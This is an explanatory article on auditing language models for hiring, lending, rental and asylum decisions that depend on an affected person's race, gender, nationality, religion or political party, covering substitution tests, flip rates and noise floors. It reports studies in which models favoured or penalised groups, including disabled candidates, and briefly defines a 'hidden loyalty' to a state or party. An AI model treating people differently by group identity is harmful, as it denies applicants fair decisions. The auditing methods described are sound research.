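# Auditing AI models for decisions that depend on the group identity of affected people

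## What it means for a decision to depend on group identity

Employers, lenders and landlords have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help assess applicants. An audit for group bias tests whether such a model would have decided differently had the person belonged to another group. Decisions can depend on religion, nationality or political affiliation, but most published evidence concerns race and gender, and conclusions about the other three often rest on analogy. The *affected person* is the person a decision is about or for. The *identity cue* is the detail that signals their group, such as a name, a stated religion, a passport or a party office on a CV.

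An applicant requests an unsecured loan of USD 10,000 over three years. The applicant has held a full-time job for three years, earns USD 50,000, pays USD 500 a month on existing debts, has a credit score of 680 and has missed no payment in five years. A model rates the file from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve), then rates it again with only the applicant's citizenship changed, from a "Western" country to a "non-Western" one. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, gave files like this to 18 models, ten times each, while also varying race, gender, age and education. Non-Western citizenship lowered the credit rating by 0.61 points on average (95% confidence interval −1.27 to 0.06), so the true average effect could be zero. In a hiring version, the same change raised ratings by 0.20 points, and in a rental version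 it made almost no difference.

The citizenship effect went in different directions in different models, so the average across all 18 could hide the effect in the one model a bank would probably use. The "non-Western" category also combines Iranian and South Korean applicants, so the average might barely change if a model marked down only one of those nationalities.

### Whose identity is at stake

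In the loan example, the applicant is the affected person, the loan officer who types the request is the user, and the bank is the party the work is done for. The identity of any of the three might change the result, and a test that varies only one party's identity gives little evidence about the effects of the other two.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) distinguishes "first-person" fairness, towards the user, from "third-person" fairness, towards people whom a system ranks or judges. To study the first kind, the researchers regenerated replies to real chat requests under different user names. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies. This result is reassuring for people asking for help under their own names, but it doesn't cover people being judged, such as loan applicants, because only the user's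 name was changed. The study compared two genders and four races, but not religions, nationalities or political parties, though it mentions reports of bias against Muslim names in GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The way a user writes can also suggest their identity, even if they give no name. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models change their salary recommendations, and even their answers to politically charged factual questions, depending on the identity that the writing suggests. A user who asks a chatbot what salary to request is also the person affected by its answer.

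Auditors can easily overlook the party for whom a model does the work. For example, a model that drafts grant applications for a mosque and a church, or checks contracts for the ministries of two rival states, might work less carefully for one of them. Swapping names in applicants' files would not reveal this difference.

### Why even-handed answers are weak evidence about decisions

The political tests that developers publish mostly concern conversation. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), models answered 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached a contested question from opposite sides, and a second model graded the replies for equal depth, acknowledgement of opposing views and refusals. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 questions, in which answers were scored for faults such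 as one-sided coverage or political opinions stated as the model's own.

Neither test requires a model to choose between people. A model could write equally good essays for and against a party's health policy and still rate a CV lower when it lists an office in that party. The essay test would miss this because it contains no CVs. Anthropic cautions that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results.

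There is some evidence that models' answers about fairness differ from their decisions. The closest study to this subject is *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which tested older GPT models in the role of immigration officers. Asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered that gender should not influence an immigration decision, but when models had to choose between fictional applicants, their choices slightly favoured women. Nationality mostly made no statistically significant difference. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found a related pattern in question-answering, where models that avoid stereotypes when a question names a group show more bias when the question only hints at the group. Answering questions about stereotypes is quite different from deciding whether to approve a loan, so this result supports the idea that models' answers and decisions differ but doesn't establish it. For politics in particular, an even-handedness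 score gives a hiring manager very little evidence about whether a model would favour applicants for their political views.

### Different treatment and different impact

*p(x, g)* is the probability that the model approves a file with identity cue *g* and other contents *x*. *Different treatment* occurs when *p(x, a)* and *p(x, b)* differ for the same *x*, so the identity changes the decision. *Different impact* occurs when a rule that does not use *g* still produces unequal results because the two groups' files differ in *x*. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

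Suppose a lender approves only applicants with two years of domestic credit history, and approves all of them. If 80% of citizens who apply have that history but only 30% of recent immigrants do, the groups' approval rates will differ by 50 percentage points, even though changing the citizenship listed in any one application would not change the decision. Conversely, a lender might demand a higher credit score from foreigners and still approve both groups at the same rate, if the foreigners who applied happened to have higher scores.

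*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) illustrates the distinction with two American lawsuits. In one, a trucking company's physical abilities test allegedly put female applicants at a disadvantage. In the other, staff at a retail chain had told a man that the chain did not consider men for sales jobs.

Unequal results alone cannot reveal which of the two is going on. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in Texas. Counting only top marks, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones; with a slightly lower bar, White applicants did better; lower still, the groups were about level. Perhaps the model was biased, or perhaps the applicants differed. To find out, the researchers rewrote each dossier in eight versions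 that differed only in signals of race and gender, and gave them to eight models. The models generally rated the female and minority versions moderately higher. That is different treatment, and the first comparison could not have established it. (Ratios between selection rates have their own place in law and in the auditing of deployed systems.)

Deleting names does not solve either problem. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals, group differences in outcome hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender accurately from what remained.

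Some cases don't fit clearly under either definition. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, criticises some earlier tests for stating the applicant's race outright, because disparities in practice more commonly work through proxies, details that correlate with race without naming it. An applicant's neighbourhood could be one. If a model has learned that loans in some districts default more often, and applies that to everyone, it is following a neutral rule with unequal results. If it treats the district as a sign of who lives there, the neighbourhood is an identity cue. The denial rates look the same either way. Language raises a similar difficulty for nationality. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved a small loan requested in flawless English and rejected it when the same financial details came with frequent grammatical errors.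 One example could be chance, but a lender that penalised bad grammar would most disadvantage people writing in a second language, whatever their nationality.

### When identity is legitimately relevant

Sometimes a decision should depend on group membership or something close to it. An employer has to know whether a candidate may legally work in the country. A bank has to check customers against sanctions lists, and in many countries it must examine the accounts of senior party officials more closely because of the risk of bribery. A church may require its priest to share its faith.

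Except in the church's case, these rules depend on a narrow fact (a work permit, a listing, an office), not on the nationality or party that tends to go with it. The bribery rule covers senior officials of every party, so it does not justify scrutinising one party's treasurer more than another's. An auditor can therefore state the narrow fact in the file and hold it fixed. Chupilkin did this in the hiring test, where every applicant "is legally authorized to work in the country without employer sponsorship", so any remaining effect of citizenship should not come from doubts about a permit. The loan file has no similar statement about residence, and a model that marked the foreigner down may have been guessing whether they would still be in the country in three years. The 0.61-point gap does not show whether that guess is a legitimate reason or a prejudice.

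Outside such exceptions, the presumption is against considering group identity, at least in American employment. *HireWatch* (2026), a benchmark on compliance with employment law, reproduces official guidance that employers in general should avoid asking where or when applicants worship. Under the guidance, national origin includes a region that was never a country, such as Kurdistan, and traits such as an accent. Party membership has weaker protection because the main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not politics.

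### The human field experiments

Changing one detail to see whether a decision changes is a much older method than language models. Economists needed it because employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so if two groups fare differently in survey data, an unrecorded difference in skill could always explain the gap.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They assigned the names at random, so that the quality of a résumé was unrelated to the name on it. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, 50% more often than those with African-American-sounding names (6.45%). Better credentials also increased callbacks more for résumés with White-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged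 that the experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers, and that some employers may not have noticed the name or read it as a sign of race.

Kline and colleagues repeated the idea on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 108 large American firms. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap is 2.0 points before statistical controls, 2.1 after them (the headline estimate), and 2.2 among the 72 firms that took part in every wave. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, attribute a lower figure of 1.6 points to the same experiment, as the gap that remains after comparing similar employers and occupations.

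Their experiment also provides limited evidence about politics. A small share of the résumés listed membership of a political club, which lowered contact by a statistically insignificant 0.18 points. The estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a penalty of about 1.6 points. It also pools the political clubs, so the effects of employers who favoured one party and employers who favoured the other could have cancelled out. Neither experiment was designed to vary religion or nationality.

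### Equal treatment or correction for disadvantage

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the test used on human employers, with 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, much as the human employers had. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

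Gao and colleagues consider that second result a fault, because they think a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. On this view, a person turned down because of their group has a complaint whichever group it is, and an audit's target is zero effect of group identity on decisions. Supporters of this view can also argue that a tilt towards minorities does harm. In Chupilkin's tests, White men without degrees, whose wages and health have been getting worse in the United States, had the lowest or second-lowest average in 46 of 54 combinations of model and task.

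The argument for correction is that treating equal CVs equally is fair only if the CVs are a fair record of ability. If employers have passed over a group for years, its members will have weaker CVs than their ability would otherwise have earned them, and a strictly neutral screener will carry that discrimination forward. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) cites research in which some employers reason this way on grounds of accuracy alone, inferring greater ability from the same credentials when a marginalised candidate holds them. Defenders of strict equality reply that this still judges an individual by the group.

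Both sides have reason to object to what the models do. The same study found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, which is hard to describe as a policy of correcting disadvantage. Someone who wants correction presumably wants a person to decide how large it is and who benefits, and to answer for that decision. The argument for correction is also hard to apply to religion, nationality and politics, because a group's position can vary by place and time. Christians are the majority in some countries and a persecuted minority in others, and a party's members may be favoured before an election and shut out after it. An audit can at least report the direction and size of a difference, which is useful to people on both sides.

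### Repeated runs and access to the model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually samples the next one from those probabilities, so the same loan file may score 76 on one run and 80 on the next. A single pair of answers therefore proves very little, and bias has to be measured by how often answers differ between groups and by how much. Gao and colleagues turned the randomness off, which removes the variation between runs but not the dependence on wording. Eloundou and colleagues give an example in which replacing "5" with "some" in a request eliminated a difference between the responses to two user names.

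What a tester can learn also depends on their access to the model. Most outsiders can only send it questions and collect the answers. A tester with access to the weights, the numbers set by training, can also inspect and alter the activity inside the model as it produces an answer. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used tweets by American politicians to find a direction in one model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, and changed the model's output by strengthening or removing that direction. This finding concerns the politics of a text, and a lender's decision about a Republican would need its own test. Internal access can also reveal bias that is not apparent in a model's outputs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports bias inside a model that approved mortgages at nearly equal rates for Black and White names.

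A real difference in how a model treats groups may be a *surface bias*, a shift in decisions that an identity cue triggers through learned associations and that serves nobody's interests in particular. Or it may be a sign of a *hidden loyalty*, an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular state, party, company, group or person across different tasks. The two can look alike in a single case, so telling them apart requires separate tests. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for mortgage agents, appears to show a surface bias. Models reading bank statements labelled transfers from English names as foreign 15.7% of the time, and transfers from non-English names far more often. The Chinese-made models Kimi and DeepSeek did the same to Chinese names, which a model with a hidden loyalty to China would not be expected to do.

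## Changing the identity while the case stays the same

In a *substitution test*, an auditor gives a model several versions of one case that differ only in the identity cue, and compares the decisions. The versions form a *matched set*, or a matched pair if there are only two. The field experiments on human employers could only compare averages, because an employer might have noticed the same résumé arriving twice under different names. A language model that starts each request afresh has no record of the first version when it processes the second, so an auditor can compare two decisions about the same case.

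### How the test works

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) carried out the procedure on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They used a language model to generate 96 decision topics and a template for each. Each template described a person briefly, with blanks for age, race and gender, and then asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether to offer that person a job. The questions had to be worded so that "yes" was the outcome the person would want, which meant that a higher chance of "yes" was better treatment. The researchers read all 96 templates and discarded 26. Some of these involved nobody who could benefit, such as one about whether the government should issue a weather warning. Others were about children, and filling in the age could have produced "a 90-year-old child". The remaining 70 covered decisions ranging from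 mortgages and parole to organ transplants and going on a date.

The cases should also be close calls. One of the 70 describes an accountant with glowing references who would need expensive training, so a reasonable employer could decide either way. Easy cases can hide a bias completely. In a pilot for *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who receives e-mails asking for a paper, a dataset or a CV. All five approved every request, whatever country it came from, so the researchers made the models choose between two requesters instead.

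Filling in the blanks produces the matched sets. Nine ages, three genders and five racial groups give 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 in total. Real documents are harder to alter because other details in the file may contradict the new identity. When Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each Texas teacher's application, they had to remove references to the applicant's appearance and ethnic background, as well as the locations of jobs held during college. They then asked each model to identify the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this check, an auditor might conclude that a model is unbiased when it has only failed to recognize the intended identity.

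Each version goes to the model in a separate request. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Tamkin and colleagues instead recorded *p*, the probability that the model gave to "yes". Changing the identity could lower *p* from 0.95 to 0.80 while "yes" remained the likelier answer, and a count of yeses might miss that. They converted *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because differences in probability look artificially small near 0 and 1. Their "discrimination score" is the log-odds for a given person minus the log-odds for a white 60-year-old man in the same case. If that man had a 50% chance of approval, a person with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance.

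### Flips that cancel out

For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor needs two figures. The *signed gap* is the first group's approval rate minus the second's. The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes with the identity cue. If *b* of *n* pairs get a "yes" only in the first group's version and *c* only in the second group's, the signed gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

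Suppose a letting company tests two models on 100 tenancy applications. Each application has two versions, one listing an office in Party A and the other the same office in Party B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves both versions | 60 | 60 |
| Rejects both versions | 28 | 28 |
| Approves only the Party A version | 6 | 9 |
| Approves only the Party B version | 6 | 3 |
| Signed gap | 0 points | 6 points in favour of A |
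| Flip rate | 12% | 12% |

Model 1 approves 66 applications from each party, so the gap in approvals is zero, yet 12 of the 100 applicants would have received a different decision if they had belonged to the other party. Perhaps the model approves Party A's members more often for flats in the city and Party B's more often for houses in the country. Breaking down the changed decisions by type of case would show whether it does. The changes may also have nothing to do with party, since repeated runs and trivial rewording change decisions too, and an auditor has to measure that variation separately.

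In the tests by Gao and colleagues, many flips in opposite directions cancelled out. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap of the fourteen models, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. But its decision changed in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%, which implies that about 2,180 flips favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the White one. The gap is equivalent to only about one pair in 33, so it greatly understates how often the name changed the decision. Google's Gemma-4-31B flipped only 547 pairs.

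### Choosing the cue

The clearest cue is a plain statement, such as "the applicant is a Muslim" or "a citizen of Iran". Few CVs contain one, and a model might recognise such a file as a test. Names are more realistic but much weaker cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests for medical, legal and salary advice and signalled the user's race in four ways. GPT-5.2 recognised that the user was Black 99.3% of the time when the request stated it, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time when the cue was a first name, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues got much better recognition from names, probably because they used full names chosen to signal race strongly.

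If an audit uses only a few names, the model may be reacting to those particular names rather than to the group they suggest. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 different full names for each of six groups, each on at most 12 résumés.

Affiliations are the natural cue for religion and political party. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) mentions a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". But an affiliation can also count as experience. Keita and colleagues ended each résumé with a clause about the candidate's memberships and acknowledge that some of the activities could look professionally relevant.

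Schools pose a similar problem, because where someone studied is both a qualification and a clue to their background. A historically Black college signals race, so Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities of similar rank. An auditor using a Catholic or Islamic school to signal religion would need to compare it with a secular school of equal standing.

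A language on a résumé is a skill as well as a possible sign of identity. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, adding Spanish to a résumé for an IT job that did not require it shifted one model's hiring decisions by 0.040, or about four decisions in a hundred. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés without names into 4,000 variants for Singapore, using only languages, hobbies, volunteering and student activities to suggest one of four ethnicities and either gender. They concluded that such details can materially affect hiring outcomes even after anonymisation.

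Dialect is the hardest cue to interpret because it changes the wording of the whole request. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet dialect shifted its answers more than it shifted those of the other two models they tested. OLMo-2 may have been reacting to the grammar rather than to an inferred identity. A model can also infer identity without that affecting its decision. *Beyond the Name* (2026) studied whether a candidate's ethnic and cultural background can still be recovered from résumés with identifying details removed, and cautions that being able to recover it does not establish any effect on hiring.

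The choice of cue can decide the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and type of advice, and in eight of them at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. An audit using a single cue would have contradicted the result from the majority of cues about a third of the time. These figures concern the race of people asking for advice, so they may not carry over to loan applicants' religion or party. Auditors should probably still use several cues in those cases and report the result for each one.

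### What else a name conveys

A reader of a CV may take "Lakisha" as a sign of a poor neighbourhood as well as of race. An uncommon name may also take up more tokens, the chunks of text that models read, and Keita and colleagues cite research in which the number of tokens changed the results. A gap between two sets of names might therefore reflect mostly class or rarity rather than race.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. Changing the name on a CV alters at most a few of these. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects more radically that these social facts are part of what a racial category is, so no pure effect of race is left to measure once an experimenter has controlled for them all. Whether a difference counts as discrimination is then partly a moral question about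 the category, which an experiment alone cannot answer.

One reply, from Keita and colleagues, is that they claim only to measure the response to the whole bundle of cues, because the cues also appear together on a real résumé. An applicant whom a model rejects because of her name has grounds for complaint whether the model associated the name with her race or with poverty. This seems right, and measuring the whole bundle is enough to show that a screener treats people with certain names worse. But it doesn't identify the cause, which anyone who wants to fix the screener will need to know.

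Auditors can partly separate the effects of cues that usually change together. Every model Keita and colleagues tested had given higher salary estimates to the male versions of their résumés. On 300 résumés, they varied the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Auditors could separate class from race in the same way, by choosing upper-class and working-class names within each racial group.

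### The causal-model definition

In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a different standard, *counterfactual fairness*. Let *A* be a person's group and *X* the contents of their file. Let *Ŷ*(*g*) be the decision that person would have received had they belonged to group *g*, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision *y* and every other group *b*,

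*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*b*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

A substitution test changes only one line of an immigrant's loan file. Kusner's definition is instead based on the file the same person would have had if they had been born a citizen. That file would probably show a longer domestic credit history, and perhaps a different job.

A decision rule can pass either standard and fail the other. A lender that requires two years of domestic credit history from everyone passes a substitution test on citizenship, but fails Kusner's standard if the applicant lacks that history because they are foreign. A lender that gives immigrants extra points to exactly offset the history they could not have built up fails the substitution test, but may satisfy Kusner's standard. This resembles the disagreement between treating people equally and correcting for disadvantage.

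Kusner's standard requires a causal model of how nationality or religion affects a person's life, and people will disagree about that model, while a substitution test needs only the file. *PopResume* (2026) takes an intermediate position by separating disparities that arise through job-relevant qualifications, which it treats as legally permissible, from those that arise through stand-ins for group membership. Papers do not always distinguish these definitions. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) cites Kusner for a substitution test that changes "US-born" to "immigrant" in a user's description of themselves and leaves everything else fixed.

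### What the tests found for race and gender

Claude 2.0 was more likely to output "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not white than for the white 60-year-old man, and less likely to do so for people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race.

Gaebler and colleagues found the same direction for race and gender in their teacher applications, and checked whether it depended on details of the set-up. They had GPT-4 translate the instructions into a foreign language and back to reword them. They also removed the interview transcripts, and moved the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 rated women and minority candidates moderately higher each time. In the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler,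 Goel and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct a model's biases.

Gao and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the shift away from favouring White names after 2023. But their comparison includes only one earlier model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured non-white people, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and their tasks certainly differed. Gaebler and colleagues had the model summarise real teachers' applications and then score them from 1 to 5, while Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer about made-up candidates for entry-level corporate jobs. So the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model's age.

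Some careful tests find no significant difference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Results for race and gender vary too much for anyone to safely infer from them how a model treats a religion or political party.

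### Nationality

Even when the file settles what a person may legally do, their nationality still suggests wealth, language and the quality of their country's universities.

*Need or Reputation?* shows how much a country's wealth can affect whom a model helps. The model played a professor who could help either a person from one of 32 "Global North" countries or a person from one of 80 "Global South" countries. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models favored the North, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing the person from the South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%. In an earlier e-mail experiment, human professors were less likely to send papers to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German ones.

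The large models seem to have been responding mostly to poverty. They almost always chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda, but chose people from Qatar and Saudi Arabia much less often, although the classification also places those countries in the South. When the two countries being compared had the same average income, the preference for people from the South was weak or absent. The name "Georgia" was also ambiguous, and 39% of Claude's explanations involving it mentioned that it might mean the American state.

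This is the most thorough test of nationality so far, with 112 countries and about 304,000 usable decisions, but the stakes were low. Favoring requesters from poorer countries could be reasonable when they are asking for a free copy of a paper. It would be harder to defend in a loan decision, because national income is weak evidence of whether an individual applicant will repay.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested higher-stakes decisions. Working with the Dutch employment agency, they put Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Mexican, European-American and African-American backgrounds into Tamkin's 70 templates, in English and in Dutch. In English, with the background stated outright, GPT-3.5's log-odds of approval were 0.13 lower for a Turkish person than for a European-American, 0.09 lower for a Moroccan and 0.06 lower for a Dutch person. For the baseline 65-year-old man,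 a Turkish background would reduce the chance of approval from about 52% to 49%. In the newer GPT-4o, these differences were all within 0.04 of zero. Being African-American raised GPT-4o's log-odds by 0.33, so race had a much larger effect than foreign background in this test.

However, "Turkish background" also describes Dutch citizens with Turkish grandparents, so it is not quite a nationality. The 70 decisions also include some about work visas and passports, where citizenship is legally relevant, and the averages combine these with decisions about refunds and scholarships.

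Chupilkin's loan test, which found no clear effect of citizenship, is still the closest thing to direct evidence on lending. Bias could also enter before the loan decision. In *MortarBench*, models labelled transfers from non-English names as foreign 74.0% of the time, and four of them did so in all 120 cases with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. A lender that then asked for extra paperwork on "foreign" deposits would burden these customers most, even if its final decisions were unbiased.

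Nationality can also change how a model judges what someone says. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" instead of "a person". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6%. Its agreement fell by about 24% on politics and international relations. The models were rating statements, but a similar bias could affect how they assess interview answers or grant proposals when the applicant's nationality is known.

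There seems to be no completed substitution test for asylum decisions. The closest study is *Digital Gatekeepers*, which covers 10,000 choices between would-be immigrants to the United States. Nine attributes of each profile varied randomly at once, including education, job plans and country of origin, so the researchers estimated the effect of each attribute by regression instead of comparing matched files. GPT-4 was 97.5% more likely to admit someone with a contract from an American employer than someone who planned to look for work after arriving.

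A test using asylum cases would be difficult to build because the country of origin is part of the evidence. *Digital Gatekeepers* includes a profile of a German construction worker fleeing political or religious persecution. Changing "Germany" to "Sudan" would make the claim more plausible, so if the model changed its answer, the change might be justified. An auditor could instead compare countries with similar records of persecution, or give the model the same report on the danger the applicant faces in every version of the case.

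### Religion

Religion overlaps with ethnicity, and models have learned the overlap. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when four models described people, those with Black names had the highest proportion of Muslims. Changing "Emily" to "Fatima" therefore changes religion, ethnicity and probably presumed nationality together. Keita and colleagues included Arab candidates, which few studies do, but an Arab may be Christian, and the clause about each candidate's memberships and language also differs between groups. They report that differences between ethnic groups varied more from model to model than the difference between men and women. To isolate religion, an auditor could keep the same Arabic name in both versions and have the candidate volunteer at a church in one and a mosque in the other.

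The best-known finding comes from an older test of text completion. In 2021, Abid and colleagues reported that GPT-3, asked to continue a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place, wrote something violent in about 66% of trials. In another set of tests, it completed an analogy by linking Muslims with terrorists 23% of the time. Current models are very different, and even for GPT-3, a violent story is poor evidence of how the model would decide a loan application.

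*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a test using cases about hiring, lending, refugee claims and content moderation in which the evidence could support either outcome. The test replaces "Muslim" with "Christian", "Jewish", "Hindu" or "secular" and compares the decisions. The abstract reports gaps of 9 to 22 percentage points between Muslim and other cases, but the limitations section describes the numerical results as placeholders, so they are not evidence. The headline measure averages the absolute difference within each pair, which can never be negative, so random variation alone would produce a positive "asymmetry". The planned signed version of this measure would be the better one to use.

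No finished study appears to have tested whether a current model's decisions in hiring, lending, asylum or triage change when only the affected person's religion is changed. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), which examines religious framing in financial advice, calls the literature on religious bias in AI "scant and still emerging". Indian research on caste, which has close historical ties to religion, is slightly further along, but its findings are inconsistent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the caste- and region-associated names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

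### Political party

The evidence on party is weaker still. Research on models and politics mostly measures what models say about parties. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) analysed 5,280 responses from six models and classed more than 91% of each model's responses as biased in what they associated with parties, but it did not test decisions about party members. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses hiring instructions that tell the model to ignore political orientation, but the results Keita and colleagues cite from it concern race and gender.

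In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues varied political affiliation, among other details, in résumés they gave to models of the time. Gao and colleagues object that those résumés came from real people with different education and experience, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single attribute. No one appears to have published a substitution test of party affiliation on current models for hiring, lending, asylum or triage.

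Such a test would need care because party membership suggests other things about a person. In the United States it correlates with race, religion, age and region, so a model that rejected a Republican might be reacting to a presumed religion. Holding party office also suggests an ability to organise people. An auditor could write three versions of the case in which the candidate holds the same post, such as county treasurer, in one party, another party or a gardening society. If both party versions did worse than the gardening version, the model would be penalising political activity in general. If only one did, the auditor could specify the same religion and region in every version and see whether the gap remained.

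## Telling a group effect from random variation

To tell whether the 12% flip rate of the letting company's Model 1 has anything to do with party, an auditor has to know how often the model's decision changes when the same application is run again. This difference between repeated runs of the same input is called the *noise floor*.

### Measuring the noise floor

An auditor submits each file several times, in separate requests, and counts how often two runs disagree. If a model approves a file in *k* of *R* runs, then *k*(*R* − *k*) of the *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs of runs disagree. Seven approvals in ten runs give 21 disagreements among 45 pairs, or 47%. The average disagreement rate over all files is the floor for that decision.

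In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI models make six medical decisions about each of sixteen invented patients, and repeated each decision ten times. With their main model, 8.7% of pairs of runs gave different answers. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall rate, or floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the size of the model nor its maker explained how the models ranked. An auditor therefore can't assume that a floor measured on one model or decision applies to another. Most of the variation came from a few close calls, since 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision got the same answer all ten times. Substitution tests use close calls on purpose, so their floors will tend to be high.

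Setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which turns off random sampling, usually reduces random variation but does not always remove it. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped contradicting themselves, but a model on a commercial server still did so in 2.3% of pairs. Turning off sampling also changes what the audit tests. Suppose a model approves a file with probability 0.51 for one party's member and 0.49 for the other's. With sampling, it approves the two at nearly the same rate, but at temperature zero it would approve the first and reject the second every time. The audit should therefore use sampling if the lender's system does.

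The floor also has to come from the same kind of comparison as the flip rate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about prescribing a strong opioid in 17.9% of repeated runs. When the patient's stated race or sex changed but the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, stayed fixed, only 5.7% of decisions changed. Comparing these two figures would misleadingly suggest that changing the patient's race or sex made the model more consistent. When the seeds also differed, 19.3% of decisions changed, which is close to the floor.

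Even a correctly measured floor leaves the flip rate a weak guide to bias. If *p* and *q* are the chances of approval under two identities, the expected flip rate in separate runs is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = (average of the two floors) + (*p* − *q*)².

If a model approves a file 50% of the time for a member of Party A and 60% of the time for a member of Party B, the floors (how often two runs of the same version disagree) are 50% and 48%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 50%, one point above the average of the two floors, although the applicants' chances of approval differ by ten points. So a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness, and the auditor has to look at which way the decisions flipped.

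### McNemar's test

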